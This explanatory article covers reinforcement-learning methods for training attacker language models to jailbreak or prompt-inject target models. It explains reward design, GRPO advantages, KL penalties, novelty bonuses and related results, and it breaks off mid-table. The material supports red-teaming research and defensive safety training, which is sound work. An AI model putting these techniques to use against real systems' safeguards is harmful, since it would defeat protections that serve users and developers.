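# Attacker models trained with reinforcement learning to find jailbreaks

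## How an attacker model learns from a target's refusals

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write about almost anything in the text they learned from, including things their developers don't want them to explain, so developers train them to refuse some requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give the forbidden help anyway. People have written jailbreaks by hand since the first popular chatbots appeared, and since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to write attacks. The attacker model sends prompts to a target model, and a judge scores the replies. Reinforcement learning (RL), a family of methods that makes outputs more likely when they earn reward, then shifts the attacker toward the prompts that scored well. Much of this work comes from the companies that build the targets, which want to find the failures before others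 do.

### Refusal training and its gaps

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026), OpenAI's account of its own attacker, compares two ways that developers teach refusal. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests. In RL, the developer gives the model malicious prompts and rewards it for replying safely, either by refusing or by giving only the harmless part of an answer. With both methods, the model learns a tendency rather than an explicit rule. When requests are phrased in ways the training set didn't include, the tendency carries over to some better than others.

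Red teaming is the search for cases where a model's safety training carries over badly. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) made the early case for automating it in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed one, and took Tay down after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Human testers are expensive, and their number limits how many failures they find and how varied those are. Wallace and colleagues object to reusing the attacks testers have already found, because the collection is small, a model in training soon overfits to its patterns, and an adversary who adapts can still get through. Fixed benchmarks have a similar problem. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, Padmakumar, Derczynski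 and colleagues (2026) point out that safety training can saturate a benchmark while new jailbreaks keep appearing, whereas an automated attacker can adjust to a particular target's weaknesses. They still want human testers, as did Perez and colleagues, who proposed automation as a complement.

Much of the recent work concerns a neighbouring problem, prompt injection. In a jailbreak, the person typing wants something that the developer's content policy forbids. A prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its developer or user did not authorise, and the instructed act may be ordinary. For example, an assistant has been hijacked if it forwards a file because of an instruction in an incoming email, even though it would be right to forward the same file at its user's request. Wallace and colleagues call this indirect injection, because the text arrives through something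 the model reads, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. They use "direct injection" for cases where a user's own message overrides the developer's instructions, such as an instruction never to reveal a PIN. Refusal training does little against prompt injection, because the content of the request gives no reason to refuse. The defence has to depend on who is asking, so developers train models to rank instructions by source.

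The difference affects an attacker's training mainly through the scoring. A short program can check whether a PIN appeared in the reply, but another language model usually judges whether a reply gives real help with something harmful. The rest of the training setup is nearly the same, and Wallace and colleagues train a single attacker on both problems.

### Once through the loop

One round of training goes like this:

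1. The attacker receives a goal, a short description of the behaviour it should bring about in the target.
2. The attacker writes a prompt, or more often several alternative prompts for the same goal.
3. The target replies to each prompt.
4. A judge scores each reply against the goal.
5. A training program changes the attacker's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that high-scoring prompts become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

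Then the round starts again with new goals and a slightly different attacker. In the simplest setup, the target never changes. The judge can be a classifier, a language model with a scoring guide, or a few lines of code. Perez and colleagues mention a classifier for offensive text and a program that looks for social security numbers.

The target contributes only its replies to the attacker's training. Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) make this explicit in the design they describe in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, a study from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The program that updates their attacker works from a finished batch of scored attempts and never contacts the target or the judge. The target can therefore be anything that takes text and returns text, including a complete product with filters around the model.

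This is black-box access, meaning the attacker can send prompts and read replies but cannot see the target's weights. Papers differ on what else the term rules out. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also excludes the target's logits, the raw scores it assigns to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Wallace and colleagues also call their attacker's access black-box, but they often let it see how probable the target found each token. This gives the attacker an advantage, since these probabilities could show a refusal weakening before any reply changes. Outsiders attacking a commercial model often have no similar information.

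Trained attackers store what they have learned in their weights and can apply it to a new goal immediately. Search methods such as PAIR and TAP leave the attacking model unchanged and have it repeatedly rewrite a prompt based on the target's replies, so the whole search must be repeated for each new goal. White-box methods need access to the target's weights because they use its internal gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacks these methods produce tend to look unnatural. Trained attackers can also use search. OpenAI's, for example, tries out drafts on the target before submitting one.

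### What imitation gives and what reward adds

Many attackers go through SFT before any RL. The trainer collects prompts that have worked, or that resemble ones that have, and trains the model to make similar text more likely. Guo and colleagues explain that an ordinary language model has little knowledge of jailbreaks and often writes prompts that drift from the goal, so an attacker that began with RL would rarely succeed. After SFT, some of the attacker's attempts already succeed when RL begins.

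An attacker model trained by imitation learns to write prompts like its examples, whether or not they work on the current target, because no target is involved in the training. With RL, the attacker tries prompts on the target during training and becomes more likely to write those that get high-scoring replies from that target on that goal. In principle, it can end up writing prompts unlike any of the examples.

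SFT is optional, though. Padmakumar and colleagues applied RL directly to an eight-billion-parameter model that had itself been through safety training. It probably helped that, before RL, the model already succeeded on about a third of attempts at the training goals against targets of modest strength, which provided plenty of successes to reinforce from the first round.

### The objective and the KL penalty

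Guo and colleagues write down what the training tries to maximise in a form that fits most of this literature:

expected reward − β × KL(attacker ‖ reference)

The expected reward is the judge's average score over the goals in the training set, the prompts the attacker writes for them and the target's replies. The reference is a frozen copy of the model from before RL, usually the one that came out of SFT. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's distribution over prompts has moved from the reference's. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the attacker's probability for a prompt and the reference's, averaged over the prompts the attacker now writes. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference.

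To see what the penalty does, suppose the attacker knows only two prompts for a goal. Prompt A works 2% of the time and prompt B works 20% of the time. The reference model writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The results below use β = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| How often the attacker writes B | Expected reward | KL from the reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0.074 | 0 | 0.074 |
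| 72% | 0.150 | 0.374 | 0.112 |
| 100% | 0.200 | 1.204 | 0.080 |

Without the penalty, the best policy is to write B every time, but with it the best policy writes B in roughly 72% of cases and still sometimes writes A. Perez and colleagues put a KL term into their 2022 attacker to stop RL from settling on a single high-reward output, an extreme form of mode collapse. Staying close to the reference also keeps the attacker's prompts in ordinary language, which matters to anyone who wants test prompts that a real user might type. However, the penalty applies equally to useful and useless drift, so a large β holds the attacker back from a new and effective kind of prompt as much as from a degenerate one.

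### Reward and attack success rate

When the judge gives only 1 for success and 0 for failure, the expected reward is the attack success rate (ASR) for a single attempt, as Yin and colleagues note. More generally, ASR is the share of either attempts or goals on which the judge records a success, and these two shares can differ greatly.

Yin and colleagues sample ten prompts for each test case and report two success rates. ASR@1 is the fraction of all prompts that succeed, and ASR@10 is the fraction of test cases in which at least one of the ten prompts succeeds. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, their best attacker reached an ASR@1 of 18.3% and an ASR@10 of 45.0%. If every prompt had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ASR@10 would be about 87%. The actual figure is about half that because the successes are concentrated in some test cases, while in others all ten prompts fail.

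When Wallace and colleagues measure how success grows with the number of queries, they use the more generous kind of definition and count an instance as a success if at least one attack on it works. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft paper, reports the percentage of objectives for which the target produces a harmful response. An ASR therefore means little without its denominator and the query budget, which is the number of attempts the attacker had at each goal.

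### From scores to updates

The basic method for turning a batch of scores into a weight update is called a policy gradient. It raises the log-probability of each prompt in proportion to the prompt's advantage, which is how much better it scored than expected. In Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, the expected score, or baseline, comes from a second network that learns to predict the reward. This network is typically about as large as the model being trained.

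Most recent attackers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced it to train a model on mathematics problems. The model produces several outputs for the same task, and the average reward of that group serves as the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token in an output receives that output's advantage. Shao and colleagues also limit how far one update can move the model, and add the KL penalty to the training loss so that the penalty does not change the rewards being compared. An attacker model writes an attack prompt instead of a mathematical answer, and its reward comes from the judge's verdict on the target's reply rather than from marking the answer.

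Take four prompts for one goal, of which only the third succeeds. The rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.0625 for each failure and 0.5625 for the success. They average 0.1875, whose square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.433. A failure gets (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 and the success gets (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433, so the four advantages are about −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58. The update makes the third prompt more likely and the other three less likely. (Some implementations divide the squared distances by three instead of four, which gives −0.5 and 1.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, lists this choice of convention among the things the estimate depends on.)

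If two of the four prompts had succeeded, each success would have received an advantage of only 1, because GRPO gives an individual success a bigger push when successes are rarer. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1, the update as a whole points from the average failure toward the average success, and its length is multiplied by the group's standard deviation. That multiplier is 0.433 with one success in four and 0.5 with two, so the attacker learns most from an evenly split group.

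### Four refusals

If all four prompts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and each reward's distance from the mean is 0, so the formula divides zero by zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues set the advantage to zero in such cases, so the group contributes nothing to the update. The attacker can learn from a refusal only by comparing it with a reply that scored higher, and this group has none. Four successes also contribute nothing to the update.

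How often a group is unanimous depends on the target. If each prompt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of size G is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when half of all prompts succeed, 66% when one in twenty succeeds, 92% at one in a hundred and 99% at one in a thousand. *DAPO* (2025), a training system built for reasoning models, discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. At a success rate of one in a hundred, that would take about 13 groups, or just over 100 queries to the target, for each group kept. This is workable when successes are rare, but if no prompts succeed, more sampling won't produce a mixed group.

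Yin and colleagues used two published RL methods to train attackers directly against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Both attackers scored 0% on a prompt-injection benchmark of 560 test cases, even with ten attempts per case. The researchers call this a cold-start problem and distinguish it from the sparse rewards that earlier methods could handle. The zeros don't show that the two targets are secure, since other attackers in the same paper broke both. They reflect how little an unskilled attacker can learn from a target that always refuses.

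This problem has led to interest in graded rewards. A judge that scores replies from 0 to 1 can distinguish a flat refusal from a reply that declines the request but discusses the subject at length. If the four failures above had scored 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0, their advantages would be about −0.82, 0, 1.63 and −0.82, so the attacker could learn from the group even though every attempt failed. Liu and colleagues score replies this way but use a separate, stricter threshold for what counts as a break, so partial credit guides training without inflating the success rate. When a filter screens prompts before they reach the target, they also give a prompt that passes the filter but is refused a higher score than one the filter blocks.

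Graded rewards help only if they track progress toward the goal. Padmakumar and colleagues assign separate reward levels to malformed output, well-formed attacks that fail and well-formed attacks that succeed. The difference between the first two levels teaches the attacker to produce usable prompts, but a group of four well-formed failures still gives it no learning signal because all four receive the same reward.

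GRPO can also amplify tiny differences in reward, because it divides by the group's own standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.01 and 0 produce exactly the same advantages as 0, 0, 1 and 0, so a score of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge, affects the attacker's training as much as a complete success would. Liu and colleagues guard against this by leaving out groups whose scores barely differ and by adding a constant to the denominator, which shrinks the advantages when the spread is small. Neither measure helps when the judge is confidently wrong, and with graded rewards its errors affect training even in rounds where every attack fails.

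## The 2022 DeepMind experiment and the problem of repetitive attacks

The method goes back to a DeepMind experiment that Perez and colleagues published in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release. Their target was Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. A hand-written prompt placed before every conversation made it act as a chatbot. The attacker model wrote opening questions for a chat, and an attack succeeded if the chatbot's reply was offensive. Gopher had no refusal training of the modern kind, so the successful questions were hardly jailbreaks in today's sense.

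The judge was a much smaller version of Gopher that Perez and colleagues fine-tuned on a public dataset of conversations in which people were paid to try to provoke chatbots. Given a conversation, it estimated the probability that the latest reply was offensive, and its classifications matched the dataset's labels about 85% of the time. It could therefore raise false alarms, and Perez and colleagues recommend that other classifiers or people check what a flawed classifier flags.

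### Four ways to write a question

The attacker was also Gopher, and the researchers used it in four ways.

In the zero-shot method, they gave the untrained attacker a one-line heading and let it write half a million different questions. The classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them. In the few-shot method, they put five of these questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing at random but strongly favouring questions that had drawn offensive replies. For the supervised method, they fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had worked. RL then started from that fine-tuned model, with the reward

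−log(1 − r)

where r is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. This reward has no ceiling. A reply that the classifier considers 99% likely to be offensive earns twice as much as one at 90%, so the attacker keeps gaining from replies that were already bad enough to count. A KL penalty held the attacker near its supervised starting point, and the researchers trained it with three strengths of penalty.

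| How the questions were written | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | Unique three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| RL, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, middle penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

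BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many word sequences two texts share. To compute Self-BLEU, the researchers compared each question with 1,000 others from the same method and kept the highest overlap.

With the strongest penalty, the RL attacker was about as successful as the human adversaries and nearly as varied. With the weakest, it succeeded three times as often, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot behaved badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. The weakest penalty had three-quarters of the weight of the strongest, so a modest reduction was enough to make the attacks much more repetitive.

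In an appendix, Perez and colleagues also reached the lower of those success rates without RL, by using few-shot prompting on a seven-billion-parameter Gopher with no training. When they most strongly favored successful questions as examples, the model drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time, with a Self-BLEU of only 33.7. However, 36% of its questions were themselves offensive, compared with 13.5% for the RL attacker with a similar success rate. Developers learn less from a chatbot's offensive reply to an insult than from an offensive reply to a polite question.

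The automated questions also exposed failures that people had missed. Of the 100 noun phrases in the chatbot's replies that were most often associated with offensive language, 37 did not appear in the human-written dataset.

### Why maximising reward leads to repetition

Suppose fifty kinds of question would work equally well on a target, and the attacker's first batch includes three of them by chance. The update makes those three more likely. Because the probabilities of all questions must add up to one, other questions become less likely on the whole, including the 47 kinds that would also have worked. The next batch then contains more of the three and fewer of the rest. The three earn reward again, and the attacker becomes even less likely to try the other 47.

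The reward does not penalize repetition. An attacker that always writes the same question scores as well as one that alternates among fifty equally good ones. If one question is even slightly better than the others, an attacker gets the highest possible score by writing only that one. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) describe the end state as a deterministic policy, one that always produces the same output. They also point out that neither the reward nor the KL penalty depends on what the attacker has written before.

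The KL penalty holds back the narrowing, as the earlier example with two prompts showed. In general, the best attacker under the penalty writes each prompt x with a probability proportional to

reference(x) × exp(reward(x) ÷ β)

where reference(x) is the probability of the prompt under the starting model and β is the weight of the penalty. Take two prompts that the starting model writes equally often, with rewards that differ by 0.2. At β = 0.1 the best attacker writes the better one about 7 times as often as the other, and at β = 0.05 about 55 times as often. A weak penalty therefore permits near-total repetition. Hong and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights and found none that gave both effective and varied attacks.

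*PISmith* (2026), a paper on attacks against prompt-injection defences, explains the difficulty by splitting the penalty into two parts:

KL(attacker ‖ reference) = cross-entropy(attacker, reference) − entropy(attacker)

Entropy measures how spread out the attacker's choices are, so reducing the KL term by raising entropy increases variety. The cross-entropy part is large when the attacker writes prompts to which the starting model assigns low probability, and the most original attacks are likely to be among them. Penalizing cross-entropy keeps the trained model close to the starting model, which is useful in ordinary safety training because the starting model behaves well. An attacker has to move away from its starting model to improve, so *PISmith* keeps the entropy part and drops the cross-entropy part.

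### Paying for novelty

An attacker with high entropy can still draw at random from the same small stock of attacks. Hong and colleagues therefore borrowed an idea from robotics and game-playing RL, where programs that earn a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations explore more. Their attacker maximises the expected value of

R(y) − β × KL − λ_E × log π(x) + λ₁ × B_words(x) + λ₂ × B_meaning(x)

Here R(y) is the toxicity score of the target's reply y, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt x. The average of −log π(x) is the attacker's entropy, so that term rewards randomness. B_words is the negative of the Self-BLEU overlap between the new prompt and all earlier ones. For B_meaning, a separate model turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. B_meaning penalizes cosine similarity between the new prompt's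 embedding and those of earlier prompts. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. The λs set the weight of each bonus.

Both novelty terms depend on the attacker's history, so the reward for a prompt falls each time the attacker writes it, and eventually another prompt earns a higher reward.

Hong and colleagues used the 137-million-parameter GPT-2 as the attacker. When the target was another GPT-2 completing film reviews, their attacker elicited toxic text about as often as one trained with ordinary RL, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it also succeeded more often, which the researchers attribute to better exploration. They then removed or replaced parts of the method, and the results support the reasoning behind it. The entropy bonus alone barely helped. Making the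 attacker's sampling more random helped more, but much less than the novelty terms did. Rewarding variety in the target's replies did little to make the prompts more varied.

The headline result was that the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts that drew replies the classifier scored as toxic from Llama 2 7B Chat. Meta had trained this model to avoid toxic output and reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a standard test. The examples in the body of the paper are much less alarming than the number of prompts suggests. In one, the model explains politely, and wrongly, that college football is not a real activity, and the classifier puts the chance of toxicity at 51%. A muddled reply to a question about becoming a doctor gets 94%. The fault in both replies is that they make little sense, and a novelty bonus rewards the attacker for finding as many kinds of such replies as the classifier will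 score as toxic.

Later groups had trouble reproducing the method's success on safety-trained targets. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a curiosity-driven attacker found no successful prompts against Llama 2 7B Chat or Google's Gemma 2B. The study used a different judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard, which probably explains part of the difference in results. The reward weights are another likely cause. Hong and colleagues warn that novelty can dominate the objective unless its weight is tuned, and that the right weight may depend on the target. When nearly every attack fails, an attacker can still earn the novelty bonus by writing varied prompts that don't work.

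### Harmful enough

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, question whether the attacker should maximise harmfulness in the first place. A tester has little reason to prefer a reply with a toxicity score of 0.96 over one at 0.83, particularly when the score comes from an imperfect classifier and mostly reflects its confidence. They turn harmfulness into a condition the attacker has to meet, and let it maximise variety subject to that condition:

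maximise E[V(x)], subject to E[h(y)] ≥ h_min

V(x) collects the novelty, entropy and KL terms that Hong and colleagues also used, h(y) is the classifier's harm score for the reply, h_min is the threshold and E stands for the average over the attacker's prompts. A second condition of the same kind limits gibberish. To train on this, they rewrite it as a contest between the attacker and an adjustable weight λ, which can't fall below zero:

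max over the attacker, min over λ, of E[V(x)] + λ × (E[h(y)] − h_min)

While the average harm score is below the threshold, λ grows and training shifts toward attacks that work. Once the average is above the threshold, λ shrinks and training shifts toward variety. Individual attacks can still fail, because the condition applies only to the average.

Zhao and colleagues also fixed a weakness in the novelty reward for meaning, which compares a new prompt with the attacker's whole history. If an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.10 to a history of 10,000 prompts, then after the attacker has written it 100 times, the next copy's average similarity is still only about 0.11, so repeating it still earns almost the full novelty reward. *DiveR-CT* instead compares each new prompt with its k nearest neighbours in the history. After k copies, all k neighbours are identical to the new prompt,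 and repeating it earns the minimum reward.

For the main comparison, they used an instruction-following GPT-2 as both attacker and target, and adjusted the curiosity-driven method so that its success rate matched their own method's. The success rate is the share of attempts that the classifier scored above 0.5. Higher numbers in both right-hand columns mean more variety, and the Vendi score estimates how many effectively different items a collection contains.

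| Attacker | Success rate | Variety of wording (from Self-BLEU) | Variety of meaning (Vendi score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.076 |
| *DiveR-CT* | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity-driven, less weight on harm | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.084 |
| *DiveR-CT*, lower threshold | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.123 |

Matching the success rates makes this a fairer test than most, because almost any attacker becomes more varied if it is allowed to fail more often. At the lower success rate, the two methods have similar Self-BLEU scores, but *DiveR-CT* is also much more varied in wording when measured by a Vendi score based on word sequences, at 0.964 against 0.559.

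The threshold should also reduce the attacker's incentive to exploit quirks of the classifier. To check, Zhao and colleagues rescored all the attacks with a second classifier not used in training. Ordinary RL lost much of its apparent success. *DiveR-CT* retained more of its success than the curiosity-driven attacker at every success level they compared.

It still counted some harmless replies as successes, though. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of its listed successes is a sarcastic remark about an emergency call, which the attacker had asked for and the classifier scored at 76%. The ordinary RL attacker in the same comparison had settled on a question that drew a polite refusal, which the classifier scored at 79%. A threshold limits how far the attacker goes to raise a faulty score, but a harmless reply scored above the threshold still counts in full. The harm score also swung above and below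 the threshold throughout training. Zhao and colleagues think these swings helped the attacker move away from established patterns, although they did not test that separately.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. If three prompts have rewards of 4, 4 and 2, a model trained to maximise reward can settle on either of the first two and never write the others. A GFlowNet should write the three prompts 40%, 40% and 20% of the time, respectively.

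The reward for a prompt x is

R(x) = exp(E[log p(toxic)] ÷ β) × reference(x)^(1/γ)

where p(toxic) is the classifier's probability for a reply and E averages over several replies to the same prompt. The second factor favours natural language. Training minimises the square of

log(Z × π(x) ÷ R(x))

with Z as a learned constant. This is zero for every prompt exactly when π(x) = R(x) ÷ Z, which is the proportional sampling that the method aims for.

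With γ = 1, this target is the optimal distribution under a KL penalty when the reward is the average log-probability of toxicity. Lee and colleagues note that GFlowNets are equivalent to a form of entropy-seeking RL when the items are sequences of text. The practical difference is that a GFlowNet can learn from old prompts as well as new ones. The trainer keeps earlier prompts in a buffer and reuses them, so a successful attack can stay in training after the attacker stops writing it.

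The method is very sensitive to β. If every reply to one prompt has a toxicity probability of 0.9 and every reply to another has 0.6, the first factor is 1.5 times as large for the first prompt at β = 1 and about 58 times as large at β = 0.1. A low β therefore brings back the repetition that the method is meant to prevent, while a high β produces varied prompts that fail to elicit toxic replies. Lee and colleagues added a second stage to deal with this. They collected all the prompts from GFlowNet training that were both toxic and natural enough, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on them, weighting every prompt equally.

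The second stage accounts for most of the final success rate. The table gives the share of prompts that drew toxic replies, for attackers trained only against Gemma 2B.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B (training target) | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 3 70B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
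| GFlowNet with second stage | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

Ordinary RL has the highest success rate on its own target but fails completely on nine of the ten other models in the experiment, because it writes almost the same prompt every time. Ranking the attackers only by success on the training target would put it above the two-stage attacker, which drew toxic replies from all ten. The GFlowNet is weak on its own, but the second stage needs the prompts it collects. When Lee and colleagues gathered prompts against Llama 2 7B Chat, the GFlowNet supplied 9,021 that were good enough, while the curiosity-driven attacker supplied none.

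Varied attacks were also more useful for training models to resist attack. Lee and colleagues trained a separate copy of Gemma 2B to refuse each attacker's prompts, then attacked every copy with all the methods. The copy trained on the two-stage attacker's prompts resisted the other RL attackers best, while none of the other copies could withstand the two-stage attacker. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that training on their more varied attacks produced a safer model than training on attacks from either ordinary RL or the curiosity-driven method.

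Neither paper directly compares *DiveR-CT* with the GFlowNet. Zhao and colleagues object that the GFlowNet approach relies on about 3,000 hand-collected toxic prompts to get started, and that matching probabilities to rewards gives the attacker no incentive to look for kinds of attack it has never seen. GFlowNets are also difficult to train. In *Stable-GFlowNet*, Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026) report that they can also collapse onto a few attacks, especially when the judge's scores are noisy. Part of their remedy is to compare prompts in pairs. If each prompt's probability is R(x) ÷ Z, Z cancels out of the ratio between two probabilities, so the trainer no longer has to estimate it.

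All the targets in these three lines of work are small or old by the standards of 2026, so the success rates can't be applied to current models. The trade-off between success and variety persisted in later work. Padmakumar and colleagues, who already gave their attacker many different goals with a scoring guide for each, tried adding a diversity term. In one setup, it slightly lowered success on goals like those in training and raised success on unfamiliar ones. When they added the same term to their best configuration, training collapsed, and they could not explain why.

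### What counts as a different attack

Each of these methods rewards variety on some measure, and the attacker learns to score well on that measure. For example, when Zhao and colleagues went back to comparing each prompt with the whole history in an ablation, the average distance in meaning rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but the other measures of variety fell. An attacker can satisfy Self-BLEU by changing the words. Embedding distance depends heavily on what the attack asks for, as *CoFiBreak* (2026) points out in work on attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Two prompts that use the same trick to request different things can look far apart, while two different tricks aimed at the same request can look close together.

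*CoFiBreak* therefore rewards the attacker for covering more strategies from a fixed list and for varying its content in ways that don't depend on the goal. Against recent commercial-grade targets, it found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful strategies as the strongest earlier method. However, measuring coverage with a fixed list misses any strategy that isn't on it, including the original attacks testers would most like to find.

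*PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, reports the same problem and calls it strategy-level mode collapse. The RL attackers it examined met their diversity targets by rewording a few strategies, and their estimated coverage of unseen attacks levelled off during training. The paper's own attacker earns a reward for strategies that aren't in a dictionary of those it has already used. The dictionary has to grow during training, or the attacker could repeat one new strategy for the full reward, as a curiosity-driven attacker can with a single unusual prompt.

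Updating the defender may push an attacker to vary its attacks even without a diversity reward, because an attack stops earning reward once the defender has learned to resist it. OpenAI's GPT-Red gets some of its variety from facing many defenders. However, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the defender only delayed the loss of variety. By the 24th iteration, attackers that had faced an updated defender were about as repetitive as those that had faced a fixed one.

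## Generated goals and scoring rubrics at OpenAI and NVIDIA

RL tends to make an attacker repeat itself, and a diversity reward has to counter this throughout training. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried supplying much of the variety before RL begins. A language model first writes a long list of goals, and RL then trains a separate attacker to write an attack for whichever goal it receives.

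An ordinary language model can write the goals because they only have to be varied. The attacks it writes tend to be varied too, but most of them fail. RL doesn't change the finished list of goals, so it stays equally varied throughout training.

Giving each goal its own test of success also reduces the reward for repetition. Suppose one prompt reliably gets the target to reply with the same insult. If the reward is a general toxicity score, the attacker gets full reward every time it uses that prompt. If the attacker has 5,000 goals, each with its own test, it gets rewarded for that prompt only on the few goals that an insult satisfies.

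Separate tests also made training on indirect prompt injection possible. No general classifier can determine whether a reply followed an injected instruction, because the same reply may suit one user's request and not another's. Beutel and colleagues believe their paper was the first to offer an automated red-teaming method for this kind of attack.

### A question for each goal

For prompt injection, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the goals, such as getting a link, an image or a set phrase into the reply. For jailbreaks, a language model wrote a list of goals based on a public collection of people's attempts to provoke a chatbot. In both cases the model also wrote a scoring criterion for each goal. The researchers wanted the jailbreak criteria to be narrow, so that a goal about a particular crime would require details of that crime rather than of crime in general.

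The criterion becomes a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, and the reward, known as a rule-based reward, is the probability that a judge model assigns to "yes". *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, used such rewards in ordinary safety training by breaking a content policy into simple propositions that a language model could check one at a time. Beutel and colleagues had a model generate a new question for each of thousands of goals.

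For prompt injection, the answer to this question is the whole measure of success. For jailbreaks, the researchers average it with a score from OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for harmful text:

success = ½ × P(yes) + ½ × moderation score

The full reward multiplies success by three other factors:

reward = success × similarity to the example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity

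The example is a sample attack that the attacker receives with each goal. It usually doesn't work, but the examples differ from one another, so an attacker that stays fairly close to them writes varied attacks. The brevity factor discourages the attacker from padding its prompts with arbitrary text to make them look more varied. Beutel and colleagues also consider short attacks more valuable to find, since real people are more likely to come across them.

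Multiplying the factors discourages the attacker from neglecting any of them. An attack that scores 0.9 for success and 0.1 for difference earns a reward of 0.09, while one that scores 0.6 on both earns 0.36. Averaging the scores would give the attacks 0.5 and 0.6, so the attacker would lose little by repeating itself.

### Several attempts at the same goal

Even with varied goals, OpenAI's attacker tended to settle on a few tactics and wrap different requests in the same format. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, later measured this kind of narrowing in an experiment at Microsoft. The attacker in this experiment trained on a fixed set of 96 goals and was rewarded only for success. After 24 updates, in each of three runs, its attacks on any one goal were only 61% to 63% as varied in meaning as the untrained model's, while its success rate on first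 attempts had risen by at least 58 percentage points. A longer list of goals would not necessarily have helped, because the narrowing happened within each goal.

Beutel and colleagues address this by having the attacker try the same goal several times in a row. After each attempt, the attacker learns whether it worked. From the second attempt on, it earns more for attacks that differ from the earlier ones:

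difference = 1 − similarity to the most similar earlier attempt

An exact copy therefore gets the lowest possible score.

Attempts at one goal share a subject, however, and this alone makes their embeddings similar. The researchers therefore estimate which directions in the embedding space carry the goal, using the example attacks for all the goals in a training batch, and subtract that part:

style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P

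Here φ(p) is the embedding of attack p, and P is the matrix that projects it onto the goal directions. In a simplified case, an embedding might have only three numbers, the first for the goal and the other two for style. Attacks at (0.9, 0.44, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.44) then have the same goal but nothing in common stylistically. Their cosine similarity is 0.81 with the first number included and 0 without it.

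Real embeddings won't separate this cleanly. The example attacks have their own styles, so subtracting the directions they span probably removes some of the style too.

### Success at what?

OpenAI's experiments targeted GPT-4 Turbo. The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and had no safety training, since a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. The researchers trained each kind of attacker three times and gave it ten attempts at every goal in a held-out test set. The table shows the averages for jailbreaks. Both diversity scores come from cosine similarity, and higher scores mean more variety.

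| Attacker | Attempts that drew a reply flagged as harmful | Attempts that achieved the assigned goal | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
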